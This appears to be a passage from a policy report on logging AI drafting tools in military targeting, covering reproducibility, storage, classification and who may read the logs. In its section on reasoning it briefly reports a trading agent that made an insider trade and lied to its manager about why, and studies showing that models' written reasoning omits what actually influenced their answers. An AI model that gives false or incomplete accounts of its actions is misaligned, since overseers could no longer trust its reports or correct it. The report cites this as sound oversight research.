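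The output field should hold exactly what the model produced, before any other program changes it. In the *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) project, the software filled in a default when it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's answer, and the stored records don't distinguish these defaults from real answers. A drafting tool with the same flaw could log "probable" when the model had given no estimate. Some of the project's logs also lacked the results the model's tools had returned, so they couldn't show whether the evidence supported the decision.

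The approval field could also hold two things that Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend, a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action and a record of what the approver saw when asked to approve. In the warehouse example, that record would show whether the commander's screen displayed the date of Report C.

### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log could save that text. But the reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer, so it may not supply the missing explanation for "probable."

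In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. For hints that invited the model to agree with another person's opinion, the overall rate was 53.9 percent. The officer's request for a summary *supporting* a strike was a similar invitation, so the reasoning might give several grounds for "probable" without mentioning what the officer wanted.

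Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trading agent made an insider trade and gave its manager a false reason for it. They rank an agent's own account as the weakest evidence in the record.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log, partly because its form differs between models and some companies may forbid customers to store it. A headquarters should still save the reasoning where the contract allows. In Young's test, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, so an investigator who had only the answers would miss many leads. But the log should label the reasoning as the model's own account, which investigators should check against the prompt and the sources.

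### Why the same request may give a different draft

Even with every field in the table, an investigator may be unable to rerun a request because the model is no longer available. Companies retire hosted models on a few months' notice, as Suzuki (2026) notes in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. The government can also withdraw a model, as it did when it ordered Claude out of defense work.

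The same search could also return a different set of three, because analysts add reports to the archive every day. Results can change even if the archive doesn't. When Suzuki rebuilt an index from identical documents with the default settings of Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, the results changed for 3 of 33 queries. An investigator can avoid this problem by giving the model the saved passages instead of repeating the search.

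The draft can differ even with the same model, the same passages and a temperature of zero, a setting that should remove all chance from the choice of words. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large open-weight model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or word pieces). At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City."

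The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server saves time by handling several users' requests as one batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the server's chips add numbers, which can slightly change the rounded result. The officer's draft may therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at 14:12, which a log of the officer's session wouldn't show. The rounding usually makes no difference to the text. But if the model rates "probable" and "possible" almost equally, a rounding difference can change which one it writes, and everything it writes afterward builds on that word.

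Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. With the fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 26 seconds without the fix and 42 seconds with the faster of its two versions.

Later work reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a popular program for running models, with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. Suzuki measured a slowdown of 18 percent in a 2026 test on another program. The tests used different models and workloads, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

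Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that the standard way of making answers repeatable slows every request on the server. When one request out of 11 needed a repeatable answer, total output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens a second. In their alternative, the server generates all text at normal speed, then rechecks short blocks in a fixed way only for requests that need repeatable answers. A headquarters could turn this on for target summaries and leave it off for travel paperwork.

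Like batching, caching is a hidden influence on a model's output. Servers save earlier calculations and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 multi-step tasks, one request at a time. Repeated runs all matched exactly without reuse, but with it, one model took a different course in 37.4 percent of tasks, and a compressed version of that model did so in 82.5 percent. A separate test on math problems found no clear effect on overall accuracy, though some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

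### A test on current commercial models

Suzuki's October 2026 experiment is the closest to the warehouse tool, because the models had to judge documents and quote evidence. Suzuki asked seven commercial models, each through two services, whether public documents for blood glucose meters met certain requirements. Each of the 14 combinations of model and service received the same 70 requests five times a day for two days.

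None of the 14 models gave the same output every time, and 12 changed at least one verdict. On one request, Claude Opus 5.5 judged a requirement satisfied in one run, not satisfied in another, and impossible to determine in the other three. The cited passages changed more often than the verdicts. In one day, the same model changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests and its citations on 23. If the warehouse tool behaved like this, a rerun might keep the word "probable" but cite a different report to support it.

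Users often can't choose temperature zero. Eight of the combinations rejected the setting, and four accepted it but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. Results also varied by service. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages on 11 requests through Anthropic's service but on only one through Amazon's. The model identifier in the table therefore includes the service that ran the model.

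Exact replay is possible only for an organization that controls the whole system. Suzuki built a system around an open-weight model, kept every stage unchanged from text scanning to the final verdict, and got identical results for all 776 assessments after interruptions, on other days and on a second machine. On a different type of graphics chip, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed. To replay the warehouse draft exactly, a headquarters would have to keep the model, the server software and the same type of chip.

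### Reading the record and running it again

An investigator can answer most questions about the strike from the draft the officer received and the summary the commander signed, without replaying anything. The stored draft already contains "probable," so a rerun that produced the same word would add little, and one that produced "possible" wouldn't show that the officer had seen that word.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), which concerns software development, similarly concludes that an organization can trace how it came to accept a result even if the model wouldn't produce the same output again. To do so, it needs a record that links the inputs, the material the model used, the checks people made and the version they accepted.

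Suzuki considers stored outputs weaker than a system that can reproduce them, because a stored output can't show that the approved system still works the same way. This is a good argument for the office that decides whether to keep using the tool, but an investigator needs to know what the tool wrote on May 4.

Replay is more useful for testing causes. The investigator could run the warehouse request 100 times with all three reports and 100 times without the one from 2018. If "probable" appeared in 90 drafts with the old report and in 5 without it, the old report was very likely the reason for the word. The investigator could also replace "supporting" with "assessing" and see how the drafts changed. These tests compare rates, so they work without identical outputs, but they require the original model or one that behaves much like it. They show only the model's tendencies and can't prove what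 caused a particular draft.

### How much space the log would take

Suppose a campaign has 17,000 targets, about a third more than the United States and Israel hit in the first month of the Iran war. If the software calls a model 50 times per target and each call has 200 kilobytes of text, the log would contain 850,000 calls and take up 170 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. If each target also has 20 images of 50 megabytes, the images would take up 17 terabytes, a hundred times as much as the text.

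The conclusion would hold even if the 200-kilobyte figure were much too high or too low. In Suzuki's system, a request with six retrieved passages was about 8 kilobytes. At that size, the text would total about 7 gigabytes. Suzuki's longest requests, which included whole sets of documents, were about 500 kilobytes, and at that size the total would be 425 gigabytes.

Software can avoid much of this by not saving the same text twice. An agent that works in many steps resends the whole conversation at each step. If each of 50 steps adds 4 kilobytes, saving every request in full takes 5.1 megabytes, while saving only the new text takes 200 kilobytes.

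The next table uses an assumed price of $25 per terabyte a month, roughly what large commercial cloud services have charged for ordinary storage in recent years. Storage on classified networks costs more, so the last column uses ten times that price. The period is 25 years because the National Archives then takes legal custody of a joint command's permanent files.

| Material | Size | One year | 25 years | 25 years at ten times the price |
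|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash records, one per call | 0.44 GB | $0.13 | $3 | $33 |
| Text | 170 GB | $51 | $1,275 | $12,750 |
| Images | 17 TB | $5,100 | $127,500 | $1,275,000 |

A backup would double these amounts. Even so, disk costs are no reason to discard prompts and drafts, because at the higher price the text would cost 75 cents per target for all 25 years. The images would cost $75 per target, which is a reason to ask whether the log needs its own copies of them.

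### Copies or pointers

The log can store a pointer to a source, such as a report number or a file address, instead of a copy. Pointers take almost no space, but they work only while the source stays the same. In intelligence archives, as Hohensinner and colleagues observed of training data, people edit sources over time and earlier versions can become inaccessible.

A week after the strike, an analyst might add a line to Report C: "Building converted to a grain store in 2021." An investigator who followed a pointer to the report would find that line and might conclude that the officer ignored it, even though nobody could have read it before the strike.

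| What the log keeps | If someone later edits the report | If someone later deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | The reviewer reads the new text and can't tell that it changed | Only the report's number remains |
| Pointer and hash | The reviewer knows the text changed, but not what it used to say | The reviewer can confirm a copy found elsewhere |
| Copy of the passages used | The reviewer reads what the model received | The same |
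| Copy of the whole report | The reviewer also sees what the software left out | The same |

Whole reports are worth copying because the parts the software didn't retrieve can matter. If page 1 of Report C warned that its source was unreliable and the software retrieved only page 4, a copy of the retrieved passage would leave out the warning. Text takes up so little storage space that a headquarters could copy every retrieved report in full, although each copy is one more classified document to protect.

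If the image archive never overwrites or deletes anything, the log needs only a pointer to each image and the image's hash. Otherwise the log needs copies, but it can store each image once and have several target files refer to it by its hash. If the average image covered four targets, storing each image once would reduce the 17 terabytes to 4.25.

### Search, migration and long-term care

A complete log is of little use if nobody can find anything in it. In an experiment for *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model acting as auditor searched 44 records of automated financial work for evidence. It found all the required evidence when the records were organized by stage and linked to each other, but only 43.2 percent when the same files were in no particular order. The researchers could replay all 44 decisions from the organized records and none from the unordered ones.

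Plain keyword search does badly too. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched the text of their test logs for blocked actions, only about 1.3 percent of the results were correct, so a reviewer would have had to read roughly 77 results to find one blocked action. A search on labeled fields returned only correct results. Labeling the fields takes little effort when the software writes the entry, but labeling 850,000 entries afterward is a large project.

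Moving the data also takes time. Over a satellite link of 10 megabits per second, a unit would need about 38 hours to send the 170 gigabytes of text and about 157 days to send the images. It could send the text and the latest hash each day and carry the images back on a disk. Sending the images between data centers at one gigabit per second would also take about 38 hours.

Over 25 years, an archive will have to move its files to new disks several times and probably convert some to new formats. Converting a file, unlike copying it, changes its hash, so the checking program will report the same mismatch it would report if someone had tampered with the file. The archive has to check each file against its old hash before converting it, then add an entry with the old hash, the new hash and the reason. It should also keep the original, since a conversion can lose details.

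Staff will probably cost more than storage. If the log took half the time of an archivist whose full cost is assumed to be $150,000 a year, labor would cost $75,000 a year, nearly 15 times the basic storage price for text and images together. One archivist could look after many campaigns' logs, though, so a shared archive would be much cheaper than one in each headquarters.

Keeping the model would add little storage. A model with a trillion parameters (its numerical weights), at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which costs $300 a year to store. But a commercial model's owner would have to hand over the weights, and someone would have to keep the old chips and software working for as long as an investigator might want an exact replay. Suzuki points out that medical device makers must keep their records for at least 10 years, which may be longer than a chip stays on sale. After 25 years,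 the stored draft may be the only evidence of what the model wrote.

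## Classified prompts and who may read the logs

A stored draft can help an investigator only if the investigator is allowed to read it, and most of a strike log is classified. On March 30, 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that writes the government's classification rules, sent agencies Notice 2026-01 on classified information and AI. The notice restricts what staff may type into an AI system but gives no rule for the record of what they typed (ISOO, 2026).

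### What the notice requires

ISOO prohibits staff from entering classified information into an AI system that is "Internet-enabled," connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connected to environments not accredited for such material. The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as personnel data. The warehouse officer therefore can't paste a Secret report into a public chatbot. Read literally, the ban would also keep controlled unclassified information off GenAI.mil because it has web search, although the Pentagon opened that platform for sensitive unclassified work. ISOO presumably meant the ban to depend on accreditation in all three cases.

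The rest of the notice is mostly advice that agencies should bring their technology, security and classification staff together to assess each system, and should update their own policies. The notice doesn't cover how to mark a prompt or a machine-written draft, whether to keep either, or who may read them.

ISOO also describes a "closed" AI system as one that gives consistent output for identical inputs, and gives pre-trained models without updates as an example. Suzuki's tests of commercial models contradict this, so a security officer who relied on ISOO's description might wrongly think a lost draft could be generated again.

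The Pentagon's cybersecurity guide for AI systems (DoD, 2025) also doesn't cover differences between classification levels, except to refer owners of the most restricted intelligence systems to existing policy. It does advise system owners to consider the risks of aggregating information and to check periodically whether a system's outputs call for a different security category.

### How markings reach the log

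Older rules fill part of the gap. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of classification (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) based on how much damage a leak could do. Anyone who summarizes classified material must carry its markings into the new document. Under ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), which implements the order, each paragraph normally has its own marking, and the highest one sets the level of the whole document.

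Suppose two of the warehouse reports are Secret and the third is Top Secret because it describes intercepted phone calls. The officer uses only one paragraph of the third report, and that paragraph is marked Secret, so the signed summary is Secret. A good log contains the full text of all three reports, so it is Top Secret.

The log also takes the latest declassification date among its sources. Most classified information gets a date within 25 years, but information that would identify a human source can stay classified for up to 75. If an informant supplied the eight-year-old report, the whole log could be marked to stay classified for that longer period.

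These rules can help reviewers too. A document that takes its classification from several sources must include or come with a list of them, and must identify the person who applied the markings. The list attached to the warehouse summary should include the old report, even if nobody kept the drafting session. But the list wouldn't show which claim came from which report. An officer could also base the markings on a classification guide (an official list of what to classify) and not list the reports at all.

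ISOO requires classified wikis to provide a way to log each change, who made it and when. If the headquarters had drafted its summary on a wiki, this rule would have covered the change from "probable" to "confirmed." ISOO has no equivalent rule for AI drafting tools.

### When harmless prompts add up to a secret

Classification by compilation means classifying a combination of individually unclassified items. Under the executive order, the combination must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the separate items don't reveal. DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* teaches staff the same point.

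A prompt log is very well suited to creating such a compilation because it lists one person's questions in order, with times. Suppose the officer did background research on an unclassified platform before opening the drafting tool.

| Invented prompt | What it reveals alone | What it reveals beside the others |
|---|---|---|
| "What time is sunrise in the port district on May 6?" | Nothing | The likely time of an operation |
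| "How far is the grain market from the nearest hospital?" | Nothing | The target area, and concern about casualties |
| "Why would a food warehouse need guards at night?" | Curiosity about warehouses | Headquarters doesn't know what is inside |
| "How often do commercial satellites photograph this coast?" | Nothing | How headquarters may be watching the site |

An enemy with this list could empty the building before May 6. Each question may have been acceptable on the platform, so the officer might have followed the notice exactly. But the log could now be classified even though it is stored on a system that isn't accredited for classified material.

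Someone with the right authority must decide whether the combination is classified. If existing guidance covers it, staff can apply that guidance. If the combination reveals something new, they must refer it to an official authorized to classify information in the first place. The compiled document must also explain when its parts are classified together and when they aren't. Removing names and dates might make the list above harmless, but a reviewer would then lose the sequence of events.

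Prompts on a classified network can be even more revealing. "Do we have anything after 2018 on what is inside?" reveals a gap in American knowledge. "Rewrite this without mentioning the phone intercepts" reveals the collection method the officer wants to keep out of the summary. Either prompt could justify marking the log higher than the document. But the order doesn't allow headquarters to mark every log Top Secret as a precaution. Information must stay unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, and must get the lower marking if the doubt is about the level.

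### The cost of marking and guarding a log

Under ISOO's 2010 rules, documents that staff expect to revise are working papers and need only a date and an overall marking. After 180 days, or once someone files them permanently, they need the same markings as a finished document. Saved chats must also have markings on each portion. ISOO wrote that rule for conversations between people, but a saved chatbot session looks much the same.

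The campaign log in the earlier storage estimate had 850,000 model calls. Marking them by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 2,360 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Agencies can ask ISOO to waive paragraph markings, but administrative burden alone isn't ordinarily enough to justify a waiver.

Software can do most of this work. It can copy the marking of each retrieved paragraph and give the draft the highest one. That marking will often be too high, because the draft may not use the most sensitive paragraph. ISOO's default for database queries is stricter. A system that can't work out the actual markings must show the highest level in the database and warn users not to base other classifications on the result. Under that rule, the officer would have to go back to the original reports to mark the warehouse summary, and might notice the date on the third report.

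The records are also split across networks. The background questions are on an unclassified system, the drafting session may be on a Secret one, and the intercepts on a Top Secret one. An investigator can usually assemble the whole sequence only on the highest of these, and then can't discuss it with colleagues who work on the others. Besides a clearance, a reader needs a reason to see the particular information, known as a need to know, so an investigator cleared for the intercepts might have no access to the program that supplied the satellite images.

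The full log would also be valuable to a spy, because it would show what a headquarters' staff considered, doubted and couldn't find out, rather than just the one intended strike in a target summary. The thief could be an insider like Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who maintained computer systems and posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. Tamper-evident storage doesn't prevent theft, because copying a log doesn't alter it. Storing each operation's log separately would limit what one person could take, as would an alert when someone opens an unusual number of files.

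### Logs that a contractor holds

Headquarters may not have the log. One company may have made the model, another may have built the drafting tool, and a third may run the servers. Any of them could store prompts.

In the dispute over Anthropic's supply chain label, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites undisputed testimony that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down Claude once it runs in classified clouds operated by other defense contractors. In April the company told an appeals court in the same dispute that it has no visibility into its deployed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). An investigator who asked Anthropic for the warehouse prompt would probably get nothing and would have to try the cloud operator, the maker of the drafting tool or the Pentagon.

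OpenAI has a more active role under its agreement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs its own safety software, with cleared employees "in the loop." The software includes classifiers, programs that check for prohibited uses. Classifiers must process text to check it, so OpenAI's software probably handles prompts even if no employee reads them. The announcement doesn't mention who stores the prompts or for how long.

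A contract could settle these questions. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, proposed a clause for contracts in which a language model processes government data. The clause would give the government ownership of the data, require "eyes off" handling, and bind the whole supply chain, including companies that never signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). It defines government data as "Data Inputs and Data Outputs," according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The agency's March draft included user prompts, system prompts, source documents, logs and metadata among its examples, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

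But a Pentagon contract written under the department's own purchasing rules wouldn't automatically contain this clause. Owning the logs also doesn't mean the government has a copy. Any office that shut down a Claude-based tool after the Pentagon's order without first exporting its logs may have lost them, whoever owned them. The Pentagon's cybersecurity guide covers destroying data when an AI system is shut down, but that passage doesn't include a reminder to save records first. A contract should require the company to deliver the logs in a readable format before shutdown.

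### Who can open it

| Reader | Basis for access | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Authority over the staff | Restricted programs to which the commander has no access |
| Pentagon's Inspector General | Inspector General Act | The defense secretary can block inquiries that need sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must be notified |
| Court-martial | Both sides' right to relevant evidence | The government's privilege for classified information |
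| Congress | Committee requests and subpoenas | Delay, or a claim of executive privilege |
| Public | Freedom of Information Act | Exemptions for secrets and internal deliberation |

Withholding a classified log can cause a court-martial prosecution to fail. Suppose the military charged the warehouse officer with making a false official statement by writing "confirmed." The defense would want the log, perhaps to show that a drone crew had just reported rockets. Under Military Rule of Evidence 505, the judge can review classified material privately and let the government provide a redacted version or a summary. If neither would give the officer a fair trial and the government still refused to disclose the log, the judge could dismiss the charge.

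Members of Congress don't need security clearances, and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't apply to them. But they can wait a long time for information, as they have for the findings on the Minab school strike.

Anyone may file a request under the act, including the family of someone killed in the warehouse. According to the Army's memo on keeping prompts, prompts may have to be disclosed in response to such requests. The act can also cover a log on a contractor's server if the company maintains it for the agency's records management, but it might not cover one the company keeps for its own safety checks.

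The first obstacle is Exemption 1, which lets an agency withhold material that an executive order authorizes it to keep secret and that is "in fact properly classified," according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. The current order forbids classifying material to conceal illegality or error, or to prevent embarrassment. The prompt asking for a summary *supporting* a strike may be embarrassing, but it also concerns a military operation, which is a legitimate reason to classify it. Judges usually defer to the government on classification, so the family would probably lose.

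An agency has fewer options if it left the log unclassified and notices the problem only when a request arrives. It can still classify the material, but only document by document, and the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official must take part personally or direct the work. An agency with thousands of prompts has good reason to consider classification by compilation before a request arrives.

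Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation that precedes a decision. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied it to draft opinions that the agency hadn't treated as final. The warehouse draft fits that description fairly well. The privilege exists so that people will speak frankly. Even if a language model has no frankness to protect, releasing its draft beside the signed summary would expose the officer's edit, which is human deliberation. The retrieved reports are harder to withhold on this ground because the exemption generally doesn't cover facts that an agency can separate from opinions. The deliberative privilege expires after 25 years, about when many classified records come up for automatic declassification.

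### Would officers stop asking questions?

The most useful prompt in the warehouse file might have been "What if we're wrong about this building?" An officer who expects an investigator to read it may decide not to type it. The summary would then be worse, and readers of the log would wrongly conclude that nobody had doubts. This is more serious than embarrassment over clumsy drafts.

Central banking provides evidence of how people behave when they know their deliberations will be published. In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed began publishing them with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that members then prepared more thoroughly but also conformed more. On the paper's measure of influence, the better preparation outweighed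 the added conformity. The balance could be worse in a military headquarters, because officers may have to answer for deaths and central bankers rarely do.

Officers might also move to tools that keep no record, as senior officials did when they discussed Yemen on Signal. A public chatbot would be a poor substitute for the official tool. An expert quoted in ClearanceJobs' *ChatGPT and the Lessons Shaping Government AI Use* (2026) warned that agencies can't fully verify what such services retain or reuse, and ISOO's notice prohibits entering classified material into them. A public chatbot also couldn't search the headquarters' archive, so the officer would still need the official tool to find the three reports. The log would therefore probably keep the sources and the draft, but not the officer's doubts, which the officer could raise with a colleague in person.

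Restricting who may use the log addresses this fear most directly. The military already does something similar after aircraft crashes. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the services don't use statements made under that promise for discipline. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such statements were exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. A separate investigation gathers evidence for legal purposes and can use factual material such as flight recorder data.

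The retrieved reports, model identifier, drafts and edits make up most of a generation log. Like a flight recorder, they show what happened, and an investigator should have all of them. An officer's exploratory questions are closer to a confidential statement. A headquarters could let investigators read these questions but bar supervisors from using them in performance reviews, and bar anyone from treating them as proof of what the officer believed. Full immunity would go too far, because a prompt asking the tool to hide a known school would be evidence of a crime.

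Delaying public release protects operations, since a planned strike is no longer secret once it has happened and collection methods eventually change. It does less to stop people from behaving differently because they are being recorded. Members of the Fed's rate-setting committee changed their behavior despite a five-year delay, and an officer is likely to worry more about an investigator reading the log next month than a historian reading it in 25 years.

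Sealed storage can enforce the limits on access. The software encrypts each entry as it writes it, and nobody can read the archive without a key. No single office should control the only key, because it could erase the log by destroying that key. According to the Pentagon's cybersecurity guide, this is how agencies destroy data in the cloud.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key, such as the key to an encrypted log, among several holders. Suppose the key is 7. The software picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 2*x*, and gives each of three offices one point on it: (1, 9) to the headquarters, (2, 11) to the inspector general and (3, 13) to the archive. Any two points determine the line, and so the key, but countless lines pass through any single point. Real systems apply the same principle with very large numbers and a different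 kind of arithmetic. The inspector general and the archive could open the log without the headquarters, and the log would remain readable if one office destroyed its share.

The log must stay unsealed until the commander has seen what matters for the decision, including any change from "probable" to "confirmed." The rules should also list the events that require the log to be reopened, such as a credible report of civilian deaths. If the headquarters had to approve each request to read the log, it could keep it closed indefinitely.
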